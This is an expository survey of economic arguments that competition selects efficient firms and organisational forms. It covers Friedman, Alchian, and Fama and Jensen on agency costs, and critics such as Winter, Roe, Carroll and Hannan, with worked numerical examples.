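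This defence makes the selection argument largely unnecessary, however. Economists can use the summary as long as its predictions hold, whatever the reason, and an argument about survival would not justify using it if they failed. Williamson (2009), in *Friedman (1953) and the theory of the firm*, finds the essay's main message in its first ten pages, where Friedman set economists the task of making correct predictions from simple and fruitful theories. The paragraph on natural selection comes about ten pages later, and one can accept the main message without it.

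Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, gives selection a larger role in his interpretation of Friedman. He argues that Friedman wanted to find the true causes behind what economists observe, and cites a 1963 article in which Friedman and Anna Schwartz considered what they would conclude if the output of dressmakers' pins followed the business cycle as closely as the quantity of money did. They would still have rejected a pin theory of the cycle, partly because pins are a trifling part of the economy and partly because they could think of no way for pins to affect the rest of it. Many readers have instead taken the 1953 essay to mean that the truth of assumptions doesn't matter. The essay contains passages that support each reading, and Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, calls it an "F-Mix" of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients.

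If Hoover is right, selection explains how the as-if claim could be true, an explanation of the kind Friedman and Schwartz could not give for pins. But it works only if firms that fall short of maximum profit lose resources before conditions change. Friedman offered no data on whether they lose resources or how quickly.

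## Fama and Jensen's argument that surviving organisations have the lowest total cost

Friedman treated a firm as a single decision-maker. In a large company, though, managers spend other people's money, and Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that "negligence and profusion" must follow. If he was right, we might expect owner-run firms to have driven such companies out of business long ago. Fama and Jensen set out to explain why so many organisations survive even though the people who make the important decisions bear little of the resulting gain or loss.

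### The cheapest form, with agency costs included

Fama and Jensen assume that, unless an authority dictates the form of organisation, the form that survives is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. They apply this premise only to private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, so it does not cover a ministry or a state railway. They argue that a form's costs depend jointly on its contracts, the available technology and the law. Two firms with identical machines can therefore have different costs if one firm's contracts leave its managers more room for waste.

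Suppose two forms of organisation make the same product. A company with a large factory and distant shareholders spends 80 on producing each unit and loses another 15 to agency costs. A small workshop run by its owner spends 90 on production but loses only 3 to agency costs. The factory has the lower production cost, but the workshop has the lower total cost, at 93 against 95. If workshops multiply until the price falls to 93, they cover their costs and the factories lose 2 on every unit.

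The winner can change even if production costs stay the same. If cheaper auditing reduced A's agency costs from 15 to 12, its total would fall to 92 and the factories would drive out the workshops. A new law that added 4 to B's costs would also save the factories, by raising B's total to 97. So at most, survival shows which form is cheapest under present law and monitoring methods. Fama and Jensen did not define "fiat", and it is hard to say where a legal constraint ends and fiat begins. A ban on workshops would presumably count as fiat, but a heavy enough tax on them would have the same effect.

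Suppose that a form C would have total costs of 85, but nobody has ever set one up. B still survives at 93. An economist can infer that B costs less than A, but not that B costs less than every possible form. Alchian's warning about untried actions therefore applies to contracts too. Inferring that B costs less than A also requires the strong competition that Enke assumed, since at a price of 100 both A and B would survive.

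### Who decides and who bears the risk

Fama and Jensen argued that putting most of the uncertainty on the residual claimants saves money, because everyone else has less need to monitor the organisation or renegotiate when its risks change. For example, a bakery's shop assistant on a fixed wage doesn't have to check what the bakery paid for its flour.

Conflicts arise when the residual claimants are not the people who decide. To analyse these conflicts, Fama and Jensen divided decision-making into four steps. Imagine a bus company that is thinking of buying ten electric buses:

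- Initiation: the depot manager proposes the purchase.
- Ratification: the board chooses whether to go ahead.
- Implementation: the depot manager buys the buses and runs them.
- Monitoring: a year later, the board compares the results with the proposal and sets her bonus.

Initiation and implementation usually fall to the same people, and together they make up decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control.

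The depot manager makes the proposal because she knows which routes have steep hills and which buses keep breaking down. Fama and Jensen called such knowledge "specific" when it is costly to pass on to others. They called an organisation noncomplex if one person or a few people have the specific knowledge its decisions require, and complex if that knowledge is spread among many. Size is only a rough guide to complexity. A research university may be small but complex, while a mutual fund can hold enormous assets and still depend on a few people's knowledge.

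They then proposed two hypotheses:

- If the people who manage decisions do not bear the residual risk, the organisation will separate decision management from decision control.
- If a few people both manage and control decisions, those people will hold most of the residual claims.

If "separate" and "combined" are exact opposites, the two hypotheses are logically equivalent. Both rule out an organisation in which a few people propose, approve, carry out and judge decisions while others bear the risk. The bus company would be an example if the depot manager could approve her own purchases and set her own bonus while shareholders paid for her mistakes. But both hypotheses are consistent with owners separating these steps in a firm they manage themselves. Fama and Jensen expected this in complex firms owned by their top managers, because the knowledge needed to check decisions is spread among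 the staff.

In a small bakery, separate control may not be worth its cost. If the baker is the only person who knows enough to judge which oven to buy, a board of outsiders would have to rely on her judgement. Making her the owner removes the conflict of interest, because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

This solution has costs too. The bakery needs an owner who has money and will risk it, and that person may not be the best baker. She also cannot spread her risks. Suppose a new oven costs £100,000 and is equally likely to bring in £250,000 or nothing. The average is £125,000, but a baker whose entire savings are £100,000 may well refuse to buy it. A thousand shareholders who each put in £100 and own shares in dozens of other firms would probably buy it. Fama and Jensen pointed out that owners who refuse such projects put their firms at a disadvantage in competing to survive.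 They argued that the disadvantage is smaller for small firms, which have less risk to share and need less capital.

Large firms usually need many residual claimants, and involving all of them in every decision would be expensive. The claimants therefore delegate decision control as well as decision management, and need some assurance that the same people will not do both.

### Shareholders, partners, depositors and donors

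The simplest cases are proprietorships, small partnerships and closed corporations, where the people who run the firm own most of it. Relatives and business associates may also own a part, since their other dealings with the managers give them other ways to keep the managers honest. Fama and Jensen predicted that when outsiders put venture capital into a small firm, they would insist on separating the management of important decisions from the control of those decisions.

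Anybody can buy shares in an open corporation, and shareholders don't need to have any other role in it. The share price reflects what investors expect from the managers' decisions, and a rival team of managers can bypass the board by buying the shares or by asking shareholders for their votes. Fama and Jensen thought the possibility of a takeover allows shareholders to leave the board to experts, including the company's own managers, who know its business best. Outside directors settle disputes among the managers and set their pay.

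Fama and Jensen argued that outside directors have a reason not to collude with the insiders who often nominate them, because most hold senior positions elsewhere and want a reputation for good judgement. Their fees are small, but their own market value falls if control breaks down so badly that a takeover follows. This gives them more reason to avoid visible disasters than to stop waste that is too small to attract a bidder.

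Large professional partnerships fit both hypotheses, at different levels. In a law firm, a small team manages and controls the decisions on its case, so the firm restricts residual claims to the lawyers who make such decisions. These lawyers share liability for one another's errors, so they have reason to watch and advise each other. For decisions about the whole firm, such as where to open an office or whom to admit, the partners delegate control to a committee. The committee needs no outside experts because the residual claimants are experts in law.

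The residual claimants of a financial mutual are its customers, such as the depositors of a mutual savings bank or the investors in a mutual fund. They have an unusual safeguard because they can hand back their claims at a price set by a rule. If investors withdraw £20 million from a £100 million fund, its managers lose control of a fifth of the assets, whereas the bus company's managers would still control all its buses if shareholders sold a fifth of its shares. Fama and Jensen described a withdrawal as a partial takeover that each customer can carry out alone.

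Because depositors can withdraw their money, the board of a mutual has less to do and mainly guards against fraud and theft. Fama and Jensen cited the economist Edward Herman, who described two savings and loan associations where only four depositors in total had attended annual meetings in more than a decade. Depositors may have stayed away because they relied on withdrawal, as Fama and Jensen's account suggests, or because they paid no attention at all.

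*Agency Problems and Residual Claims* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), a companion paper in the same journal issue, argues that donors would not trust an organisation whose owners could keep the donations. A nonprofit avoids this conflict by having no residual claimants. Its employees might still misuse the money, and no outsider can remove them by a takeover. Nonprofit boards therefore include few employees as voting members and consist mostly of substantial donors who serve without pay. University trustees usually know too little about research to judge it, so they rely on faculty committees and outside reviewers. Presidents and deans serve fixed terms, so the university must evaluate them regularly.

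Strictly, the hypotheses do not apply to nonprofits, because they concern those who bear residual risk and nonprofits have no residual claims. Fama and Jensen extended the hypotheses to nonprofits by treating donors like residual claimants. This is reasonable, since donors also depend on decisions they do not make, but donors' losses are harder to measure than shareholders' losses.

### The Catholic Church as an exception

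Fama and Jensen knew of one nonprofit, the Roman Catholic Church, that depends on donations but has no board of major donors with real control. Its parish councils only advise, the clergy decide how to spend the money, and little in the system appears to limit the Pope.

Fama and Jensen explained the exception by other bonds. A priest who has vowed chastity has no family whose interests could conflict with those of donors. His training concentrates on Catholic theology and is of little use outside the Church, while a Protestant minister's training puts more emphasis on social service skills. The Catholic hierarchy decides where a priest works and in return promises him a living for life. He therefore has strong reasons to want the Church to survive, and its survival depends on keeping donors satisfied. They also interpreted the lay councils of Protestant churches as a response to Catholic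 clergy who misused donations, although they accepted that Protestantism began with disputes over doctrine.

It is easy to find bonds like these once one notices that an organisation has no board, because almost any lasting organisation has some rule that could be described as protecting its donors. But Fama and Jensen also made a testable prediction that if the Church allowed priests to marry, it would need other controls to survive, such as lay councils with power over money. A good place to look for such controls would be the Eastern Catholic churches, which accept the Pope's authority and have long ordained married men. Fama and Jensen did not discuss these churches.

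### What could have refuted the theory

The clearest counterexample would be an organisation that survives in a competitive activity even though its leaders approve and judge their own decisions with other people's money and have no bonds that substitute for separate control. Fama and Jensen acknowledged that a single chief executive seems to dominate some open corporations. They argued that if decision management and control really are combined there, the company suffers in the competition for survival. But they expected that most such executives were simply good at working with the system of control.

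To test this, a researcher would have to distinguish the two kinds of executive before knowing which companies survive. They could, for example, record how often each board rejects the chief executive's proposals and then wait to see which companies fail. A researcher who classified the executives after the failures would be sure to confirm the theory.

Small nonprofits are a better test because they help distinguish Fama and Jensen's argument from a rival explanation, that organisations separate control from management only because they are too complex for one person to understand. If the rival explanation were right, a small theatre company whose artistic director makes the main decisions would not need a board. Fama and Jensen expected it to have one because the director is spending donors' money, and they reported that boards were common in performing groups, charities, private museums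 and small private hospitals. However, American law generally requires nonprofit corporations to have boards, so having one is weak evidence. It would be more informative to know whether these boards actually reject proposals and dismiss directors.

Fama and Jensen also looked only at survivors, and did not compare failure rates or measure agency costs. Suppose 95 per cent of surviving theatre companies have a board. This would support Fama and Jensen's theory if only 60 per cent of the companies that closed had one, but not if 95 per cent did. Alchian had similarly used the coin-tossers of Paris to argue that one has to know about the players who dropped out.

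Another difficulty is that several forms of organisation often survive side by side. Mutual insurers and insurers with shareholders have long sold similar policies, but the premise seems to imply that the form with lower costs should drive out the other. A defender could reply that the two have equal costs, or that they sell to different kinds of customer and so carry on different activities. The second reply is good if economists can define the activities without first looking at which forms survived in them.

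### Jensen and Meckling on who pays for waste

Fama and Jensen's paper grew out of a 1980 draft called "The Survival of Organizations". The idea that competition selects among organisational forms owes much to Alchian, whom they cited in their first footnote as an early proponent of natural selection in economics. But Alchian required a survivor only to make a positive profit, while Fama and Jensen required it to offer the lowest price. They took their treatment of agency costs from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Gindis reports that when Jensen and Meckling presented an early version of that paper at the University of Rochester, colleagues accused them of plagiarising Alchian.

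Jensen and Meckling considered an owner who manages her firm and sells part of it to outsiders. While she owns all of it, £1 of the firm's money spent on a grander office costs her £1. After she has sold 80 per cent of the shares, it costs her only 20p, so she will spend more on such perks. Investors foresee this and pay less for their shares. In simplified notation,

V = V₀ − F − M,

where V is the value of the firm, V₀ is what it would be worth without perks or monitoring, F is the cost of the perks and M is the cost of monitoring. If V₀ is £1 million and she would spend £100,000 on perks, the firm is worth £900,000. Suppose that giving shareholders the right to spend £10,000 on audits would cut the perks to £50,000. The firm is then worth £940,000, and since buyers pay more for their shares, the whole gain of £40,000 goes to the founder. If she valued the lost perks at £25,000, she would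 gladly sign a contract that lets other people check her spending.

This argument for efficiency does not depend on selection. The founder chooses the better contract because she would otherwise bear the cost of the worse one. However, investors must compete to buy the shares and estimate future waste without bias. If they underestimated the waste, the founder could sell her shares for too much and leave the buyers with the loss.

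Even with the audits, £60,000 of agency costs remain. Jensen and Meckling argued that these costs don't make the arrangement inefficient, because the firm would have to spend at least as much to remove them as it would save. They compared calling it inefficient to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce. They added in a footnote that if somebody did find a better arrangement, one would have to explain why it had not replaced the corporation. They concluded that the corporation had "survived the market test" against potential alternatives, and noted that people had been free to invent new forms. But the corporation has not been tested against forms that nobody has yet set up.

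### Waste that all rivals share

Jensen and Meckling rejected the common claim that competition removes agency costs, a claim for which they cited a 1970 essay by Friedman. A firm can survive competition if its rivals waste at least as much. In the earlier example, if every firm used form A, the price would settle at 95 and every firm would keep losing 15 to agency costs. Competition would put pressure on them only if someone offered the product for less.

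They also argued that monopoly does not increase agency costs, because a monopolist's owners gain as much from preventing a pound of waste as the owners of a competitive firm do. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, include product-market competition among the private remedies for agency costs that Jensen and Meckling and later writers proposed. Both views are partly right, because competition can penalise a firm that wastes more than its rivals but does not remove waste that is common to all of them.

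Another limit, Ma and Shleifer point out, is that Jensen and Meckling concentrated on perks. Even a modest shareholding can deter a manager from spending a dollar of company money on a perk, because she may get only a few cents' worth of benefit from it, but it is less likely to deter her from stealing the dollar, because she gains all of it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who documented the separation of ownership and control in 1932, worried mainly about such self-dealing and thought that only the law could stop it. If they were right, the open corporation's success depends partly on legal protection for shareholders, and it might not be the lowest-cost form where courts rarely enforce that protection.

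### Managers' careers, and survival as a research method

Jensen and Meckling admitted that they had not yet worked out how their analysis applied to very large corporations whose managers own few or no shares. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, proposed that the labour market disciplines such managers, because employers use a manager's past performance to decide what she is worth. Suppose a manager spends £30,000 of company money on an office refit that she values at £15,000, and employers then pay her £2,000 a year less. If she is 45 and will retire at 65, she loses £40,000 (ignoring interest) and will regret the refit. If she is 63, she loses only £4,000. The discipline is weakest for managers near retirement, and it doesn't work at all if employers can't tell who wasted the money.

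Fama and Jensen used Fama's idea to explain why managers monitor one another. Colleagues learn about each other's work at little cost, and good managers want their superiors to have that information because it raises their pay. The board can use this information when ranking and rewarding the top managers.

For the general method, they referred readers to Jensen's article "Organization Theory and Methodology", published in the same year, in which he treated survival as a guide for research. The researcher finds a practice that has lasted, supposes that it reduces some cost, and tries to identify that cost. For example, one might ask why customers of a mutual fund can withdraw their money on demand, and suggest that this protects them from bad managers. To test the suggestion, the researcher has to derive a prediction about something else, such as how often mutual funds' boards dismiss managers.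 If she just assumes that surviving practices have the lowest costs, no observation could show that a surviving practice is wasteful.

Jensen and Meckling had made several useful predictions. In bars and restaurants, where managers can easily steal or give their friends special treatment, they expected the manager to own nearly all the shares and to raise outside money by borrowing. They expected conglomerates to borrow relatively little, because conglomerates can easily switch to riskier businesses at their lenders' expense. Behind these predictions is the idea that forms of organisation differ in how they affect the costs of conflict, so different activities will use different forms. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) presents this idea as central to Jensen's work. Researchers can test such predictions in industries other than those that suggested them.

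Jensen later became less satisfied with the open corporation. According to Ma and Shleifer, in 1986 he turned his attention to managers who expand their companies too far, and in 1989 he praised leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, as a more efficient form. This view is compatible with the claim that competition eventually selects the cheapest form, as long as replacement takes time. But if it does take time, a form's survival in a given year is weak evidence that it is the cheapest, unless one also knows how fast cheaper forms spread.

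### The three arguments compared

The table's last column gives what each argument supports when its conditions hold, which may be less than readers have taken from it.

| Argument | What competition selects | What a survivor must do | What an economist may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchian | Firms, with whatever practices they happen to have | Make positive profits, by skill or by luck | Which kinds of firm will become more common when conditions change, provided that some firms already have the favoured trait |
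| Friedman | Firms' behaviour, whatever its cause | Earn close to the maximum return, or obtain resources from outside | That firms behave as though they maximised expected returns, provided that those that fall short lose resources before conditions change |
| Fama and Jensen | Organisational forms within an activity | Offer the lowest price that covers production and agency costs | That the surviving form has lower private costs than the others tried in that activity, given the law and technology, provided that competition has had time to work; not that no cheaper form is possible, or that outsiders suffer no harm |

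## The sceptics' case that survivors need not be efficient

Alchian, Friedman, and Fama and Jensen all rely on conditions that real markets may not meet. Sceptics have challenged these conditions one by one, and most of their objections weaken one of the three arguments more than the others.

### Rules and actions

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, distinguished a firm's actions from the rule that produces them. Competition rewards actions, because only actions earn money, but it has a lasting effect only if rules connect this year's actions with next year's. For example, a bakery may earn a large profit because its owner guessed correctly that Christmas would be busy. She can use the profit to expand, but her expansion will not make bakers in general better at guessing unless she can guess correctly again.

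Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains the model that Winter built on this distinction. Profitable firms reinvest their profits and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms with zero profit (after a normal return on capital) stay the same size. The industry stops changing when every firm earns zero profit. Some surviving firms may follow a rule of maximising profit, while others follow cruder rules that happen to give the same result at the current price.

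Suppose a bakery can do no better than break even, which it does by baking 100 loaves a day. One baker has worked this out, another bakes 100 because her mother did, and a third bakes 100 because that is what her oven holds. Competition cannot favour the baker who calculates, because all three earn the same. Then energy prices rise and the best output falls to 80. The first baker cuts back and breaks even, while the other two each lose £20 a day. With savings of £5,000 each, they can carry on for 250 days, so if energy prices fall again after six months, all three will still be in business.

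Friedman could reply that the maximising hypothesis correctly predicted 100 loaves, whatever the bakers' reasons. But economists usually want to predict what will happen after a change, such as a new tax, and the hypothesis would wrongly predict that all three bakers would respond to the tax by cutting back to 80. Economists therefore have the least need for the as-if claim in the long-standing conditions where it is safest.

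Winter saw another difficulty in Friedman's contrast between firms that behave like maximisers and firms that don't. He argued, in a passage that Kirman (1998) quotes in *La pensée évolutionniste dans la théorie économique néoclassique*, that economists cannot generally rank firms by how close they come to maximising, because the ranking depends on conditions that selection changes. For instance, laundries with many machines may earn the most while mechanics' wages are low. As these laundries expand, they bid up those wages, and laundries that do more by hand may then earn more.

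Kirman also quotes Robert Lucas, a defender of the standard approach, who described economics as the study of decision rules that people have tested so thoroughly that new experience hardly changes them. This is reasonable for a baker's daily output, which she can adjust 300 times a year, but less so for her choice between a partnership and a corporation, which she may make only once.

### What persists in a firm

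Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, answered the question of inheritance by comparing a firm's routines to genes. Routines are regular ways of doing things that persist in a firm and that other firms can copy. As Tokumaru explains, some govern a firm's daily operations, some its investment, and others how it changes its routines. A bakery might have a recipe, a habit of buying an oven whenever it has turned customers away for a month, and a policy of trying new recipes when sales fall.

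The full-cost pricing that Hall and Hitch found is also a routine, because the firm uses the same rule to reset its price whenever its costs change.

Routines help Alchian's argument because they last long enough for selection to act on them. They help Friedman's less, since he needs the surviving routines to earn close to the maximum in new conditions as well as old ones. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, described a case in which cruder behaviour could still lead an industry to the textbook competitive outcome. His firms "satisfice", meaning that they keep a rule while its results are good enough and look for another when they are not. The industry reaches the competitive outcome only if someone keeps trying new rules, because an industry in which every firm is satisfied will not change.

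Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, reassessed the dispute using later evolutionary theory. He set out when selection could favour maximisers, but also argued that it is not obvious what "maximising" means when firms are evolving. A simulation that Ulrich Witt published in 1986 illustrates the problem. According to Tokumaru, Witt's profit maximisers earned the highest profits but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules, mainly because they ran at almost exactly the best scale and had no margin for unexpected changes in demand. This could mean that selection works against maximisers, or that Witt's firms were maximising the wrong thing, since a real maximiser would have allowed for surprises. The as-if claim is hard to test until its defenders say which kind of maximiser they mean.

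### Good firms with bad practices

Customers buy from a whole firm, so they cannot reward good contracts separately from good machinery. Suppose one furniture maker spends 70 on producing each chair and loses another 20 to agency costs because its contracts are poor. Its rival spends 85 on production and loses only 8 to agency costs. The totals are 90 and 93, so at a price of 91 the rival closes and the poor contracts survive. A firm with the first maker's workshop and the second maker's contracts would spend 78 per chair.

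Winter argued in 1991, in an essay that Tokumaru quotes, that a very good solution to one problem can make up for blunders elsewhere, and that firms that copy the success may copy the blunders too. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, add that copying can destroy good practices. Weaker firms all improve when they imitate the leader, but they also give up the things they did better than the leader. Fang and Denrell expect this to limit progress most where one firm leads for a long time. When the leader changes, firms copy from several leaders and encounter a wider range of practices.

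This objection is a bigger problem for Fama and Jensen than for Alchian, because Fama and Jensen draw conclusions about one part of the firm. They could reply that luck evens out when there are many firms. If 100 furniture makers have good contracts and 100 have poor ones, and the two groups' workshops are equally good on average, then more of those with good contracts should survive. The reply is weak for an industry with five firms, or one where the other firms have copied a brilliant founder's company.

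### Early accidents

In 1996 the American law professor Mark Roe asked readers to imagine a road that winds because a fur trader once took a roundabout path to avoid wolves. The wolves have gone, but people have built houses and factories along the bends. Nobody would choose this route today, yet straightening the road would cost more than it would save. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on early events as well as present conditions.

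Roe separated three cases that people often confuse. In the first, the past settled which of two equally good arrangements we use, as with driving on the left or the right. In the second, we have the worse arrangement but would lose by changing it, as with the winding road. In the third, we would gain overall from a change that still does not happen, and only then is society wasting something it could now save.

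Organisations resemble the road because people adapt to them. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likens an organisation's communication channels and codes to very durable machinery. A hospital's nurses, for example, may have spent years learning its forms and abbreviations, and a better system would make that knowledge worthless. David also emphasises that people with shared experience know what to expect of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) describe how such mechanisms can reinforce themselves until an organisation has little choice left, and how it might escape this situation.

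In 1999 Roe and another law professor, Lucian Bebchuk, used path dependence to explain why corporate ownership still differed so much among rich countries. Large American companies usually had many small shareholders, while a family or another company often controlled large European ones. Bebchuk and Roe argued that those in control may block even a change that would raise the company's total value.

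Suppose a family owns half of a company whose shares are worth £100 million. Control also gives the family private benefits worth £10 million, such as jobs for relatives. If the family gave up control, it would lose these benefits, but better management would raise the value of the shares to £115 million. The combined value of the shares and private benefits would rise from £110 million to £115 million. But the family's part of that value would fall from £60 million to £57.5 million, so it keeps control. The other shareholders would gain £7.5 million and could afford to compensate the family, but if there are thousands of them, each would rather let the others pay.

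Laws can add to this effect. In the largest German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, and Roe has argued that this gives shareholders a reason to keep a large block of shares in one owner's hands as a counterweight. If he is right, a country that changed only one of these arrangements might be worse off than if it had changed both or neither. Existing owners also have the money and the motive to lobby for laws that suit them.

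The best reply draws on Jensen and Meckling's argument that a founder pays for a bad ownership structure herself when she sells her shares. New companies have no controlling family to compensate, so they should choose the better structure and gradually take business from the old ones. This reply is good where entry is easy, but much weaker where the law favours the older structure, since new companies have to obey the same law.

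### A simulation in which the weaker population can win

In *On the Historical Efficiency of Competition Between Organizational Populations*, Carroll and Harrison (1994) examined the assumption that the underlying processes could have produced only one mix of organisations at any given time, whatever the details of history. They called this historical efficiency. Much research on organisations relies on it, because without it researchers could not explain the present mix from present conditions alone.

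They tested it with a model from organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how populations of organisations grow and decline. Carroll (1996) explains the model in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*. When a form of organisation is new, lenders are wary and customers need to learn what it is. Each additional organisation makes the form more familiar, though by a smaller amount each time, so new foundings become more likely and failures less likely. Competition grows faster than the number of organisations, because N organisations form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs of rivals, which comes to 45 pairs for 10 organisations and 190 for 20. Familiarity therefore matters more than competition until the population becomes large.

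Carroll and Harrison used this model to simulate two competing populations and found that the weaker competitor could win. The result depended on early events as well as competitive strength, so an observer who saw only the final numbers could not safely infer which form was better.

A simpler calculation shows how a form that is already more common can gain share even if it is worse. Suppose founders choose each form in proportion to its quality multiplied by the square of the number of organisations already using it. Form A has quality 1.2 and form B has quality 1. If each has 10 organisations, the weights are 120 and 100, so 55 per cent of founders choose A and its share rises. If A has only 5 organisations and B has 10, the weights are 30 and 100. Only 23 per cent of founders then choose A, which is below its current share of one third, so the better form's share falls.

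Carroll and Harrison's result disproves the claim that the stronger population must win, but it does not show how often real competition locks in the weaker one. Carroll says that most tests support the model's predictions about foundings and failures. However, researchers infer familiarity from the number of organisations instead of measuring it, and critics have objected that counting organisations ignores their size. The basic model also predicts that a population will level off, so it cannot by itself explain some large declines, such as the fall in the number of American car makers from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945.

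The word "inferior" is also ambiguous here. If banks lend more cheaply to a familiar form, that form does have lower costs today, and Fama and Jensen would be right to say so. They would be wrong only if they added that the other form would have had higher costs with the same head start.

Early leads do not always last. Carroll reports that the United States had 43 brewers in 1983 and more than 400 in 1995, mainly because of microbreweries and pubs that brewed their own beer. An economist who inferred in 1983 that small breweries could not compete would have been proved wrong within a few years. In *What's on the path?*, Schneiberg (2007) studies American infrastructure industries between 1900 and 1950 and argues that an established path usually contains possibilities and resources for building alternatives. This counts against permanent lock-in, but it doesn't justify inferring that organisational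 forms are efficient because they are common in a particular year.

Carroll's data on cars also show how much a list of survivors leaves out. He and Michael Hannan identified 2,149 American car producers between 1885 and 1981, and more than 3,000 organised attempts that never reached production. A researcher who saved time by ignoring firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have missed the beginnings of Buick, Olds and Packard. The Williamson Motor Car Company raised $100,000 in 1907 and would have looked like a serious competitor, but it never made a car.

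### Reliability instead of low cost

Hannan and John Freeman, who did much to found organisational ecology, argued in 1984 that selection favours organisations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organisation repeatedly delivers the same quality on time, and an accountable one can show how it used its resources and reached its decisions. Both depend on the organisation's structure staying much the same over time. Hannan and Freeman concluded that selection favours inertia, so the survivors will be organisations that find it hard to change.

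Reliability alone is not much of a problem for Fama and Jensen. They argue that the organisation that survives is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price, and customers may want reliability. The American airline Eastern, for example, guaranteed a seat to every passenger who turned up for its shuttle flights, which meant keeping spare planes and crews. If passengers would pay for that guarantee, an airline without it was selling a different product, and Eastern's higher costs did not make it inefficient.

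Hannan and Freeman's conclusion about inertia is more troublesome. They thought that an organisation that changes its core structure is more likely to fail for a while, even if the new structure is better, because staff have to learn new roles and old relationships with suppliers and customers break down. Suppose 50 of 100 private clinics switch to a cheaper structure. If 15 of them fail during the upheaval and only 2 of the other 50 do, 48 clinics will have the old structure and 35 the cheaper one. The cheaper structure may eventually become more common if those 35 grow faster, but not if conditions change every few years and each change brings a new upheaval.

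Inertia also helps the selection argument in one respect, because organisations that rarely change have the lasting traits that Winter said selection requires. But it also stops them from adapting to one change in conditions before the next. Efficient forms then have to spread mainly through the founding of new organisations and the failure of old ones, which may take decades.

### Explaining an institution by its usefulness

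In 1985 the sociologist Mark Granovetter complained that economists explained institutions by the problems they solved and took it on faith that competition had selected them for this. His main target was Oliver Williamson, who argued that a firm takes over an activity from its suppliers when this lowers transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing deals. Granovetter thought Williamson had overlooked personal relationships. Managers who have dealt with each other for years may trust one another enough to keep trading as separate companies, so whether firms merge may depend on their managers' relationships.

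The economist Gregory Dow added in 1987 that Williamson had considered how bosses can stop subordinates from cheating the firm, but not how bosses can cheat their subordinates. Bosses also have a large say in how firms are organised. If a hierarchy survives because it suits them, the problems it solves for everyone else do not explain why it exists.

One answer is that inefficient arrangements can disappear without competition bankrupting any firms. Tokumaru cites the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who argued in 1992 that such arrangements tend not to last because members and outsiders criticise them. This does not answer Dow's objection, however, because critics at the bottom of a hierarchy may have no power to change it.

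In *A tale of two classics*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2012) makes a similar complaint about Friedman. He draws on a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, which criticised colleagues for assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Wilson accepts that one can often predict a trait from its use without knowing how it develops. Many desert insects, reptiles and birds are sandy-coloured, for example, though different mechanisms produce the colour. But a biologist who assumes that an animal is gathering as much food as possible will misunderstand its behaviour if it is also avoiding predators. Wilson thinks that Friedman did not consider enough alternatives of this kind.

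Wilson goes too far in saying that Friedman's only evidence was the success of policies based on orthodox theory, since Friedman relied mainly on the theory's record of prediction. The criticism better fits an economist who finds a long-lived practice and thinks of a cost that it might reduce, without testing that explanation.

### Is the argument circular?

The claim that efficient firms survive is circular if "efficient" just means "able to survive", because no firm could be a counterexample. But Fama and Jensen judge efficiency by total cost, which can in principle be measured without knowing who will survive. In the furniture example, the two makers had costs of 90 and 93 before either closed. The claim would be false if firms with higher costs regularly outlasted lower-cost rivals that sold the same product.

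Circularity is harder to avoid in practice, because some agency costs don't appear in any accounts. For instance, nobody can measure the residual loss directly, because nobody can observe what the firm would have produced with fully enforced contracts. Suppose an economist finds that mutual insurers have 5 per cent higher expenses than insurers with shareholders, but survive alongside them. She can always say that the mutuals must have lower hidden costs. If she does this whenever the evidence goes against her, she has made the claim circular without changing its wording. George Stigler's survivor technique, which infers efficient firm sizes from the sizes that gain market share, needs an independent check for the same reason.

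Like a researcher using Jensen's method, the economist can test her explanation by using it to predict something else. If she thinks that mutuals save money because they have no shareholders who might exploit the policyholders, she should expect them to be more common in life insurance, where a policy may last for forty years, than in car insurance, where customers can leave every year. If she finds no such difference, she should give up her explanation. Finding one would support her account of the hidden cost, though she would still have to rule out other explanations, such as tax rules that favour mutual life insurers.

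### The fitter, not the fittest

Williamson claimed less than some of his critics supposed. In a 1985 passage that Tokumaru quotes, he relied on competition only in "a general, background way" to move resources towards more efficient forms, and thought this more plausible over five or ten years than in the near term. He later called his position weak-form selection, meaning that the fitter of the available forms survive but need not be the fittest possible. He took this distinction from the economist Herbert Simon. Kirman recalls a joke that makes the same point. After hearing a long talk on how perfectly the sunflower had adapted, Gould remarked that it would have done better to grow feet and walk out of the shade.

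Weak-form selection does not support Friedman's conclusion. It predicts that the cheapest method in use will spread, but it cannot justify treating bakers as though they had found a cheaper method that nobody has tried. It is close to what Alchian claimed, and it limits Fama and Jensen's argument to comparing organisational forms that founders have actually set up.

Even this comparison is open to the sceptics' other objections. Firms with the surviving form may have had better machinery, or a head start may have lowered their costs. Before claiming that partnerships suit legal practice better than corporations do, an economist should therefore compare firms with similar resources and check whether the law allowed both forms to compete.

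In the 1990s Williamson answered the argument from history with a further test he called remediableness. An existing arrangement is presumed efficient unless someone can describe a better one that people could put in place with a net gain. This rightly stops economists from condemning the winding road because a straight one would have been better to begin with. The family-controlled company is a harder case. If a change would add £5 million to its total value, but getting thousands of shareholders to agree on compensation would cost £8 million, the existing arrangement is efficient by Williamson's test.

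Efficiency can be defined this way, but the term then becomes much less informative. If every obstacle to a change counts as a cost of making it, almost any arrangement that persists will count as efficient, even one that survives only because the people in control refuse to give it up. To keep the claim from becoming circular again, its defenders have to say in advance which obstacles count as costs, and then show that lower-cost forms become more common within something like Williamson's five or ten years.

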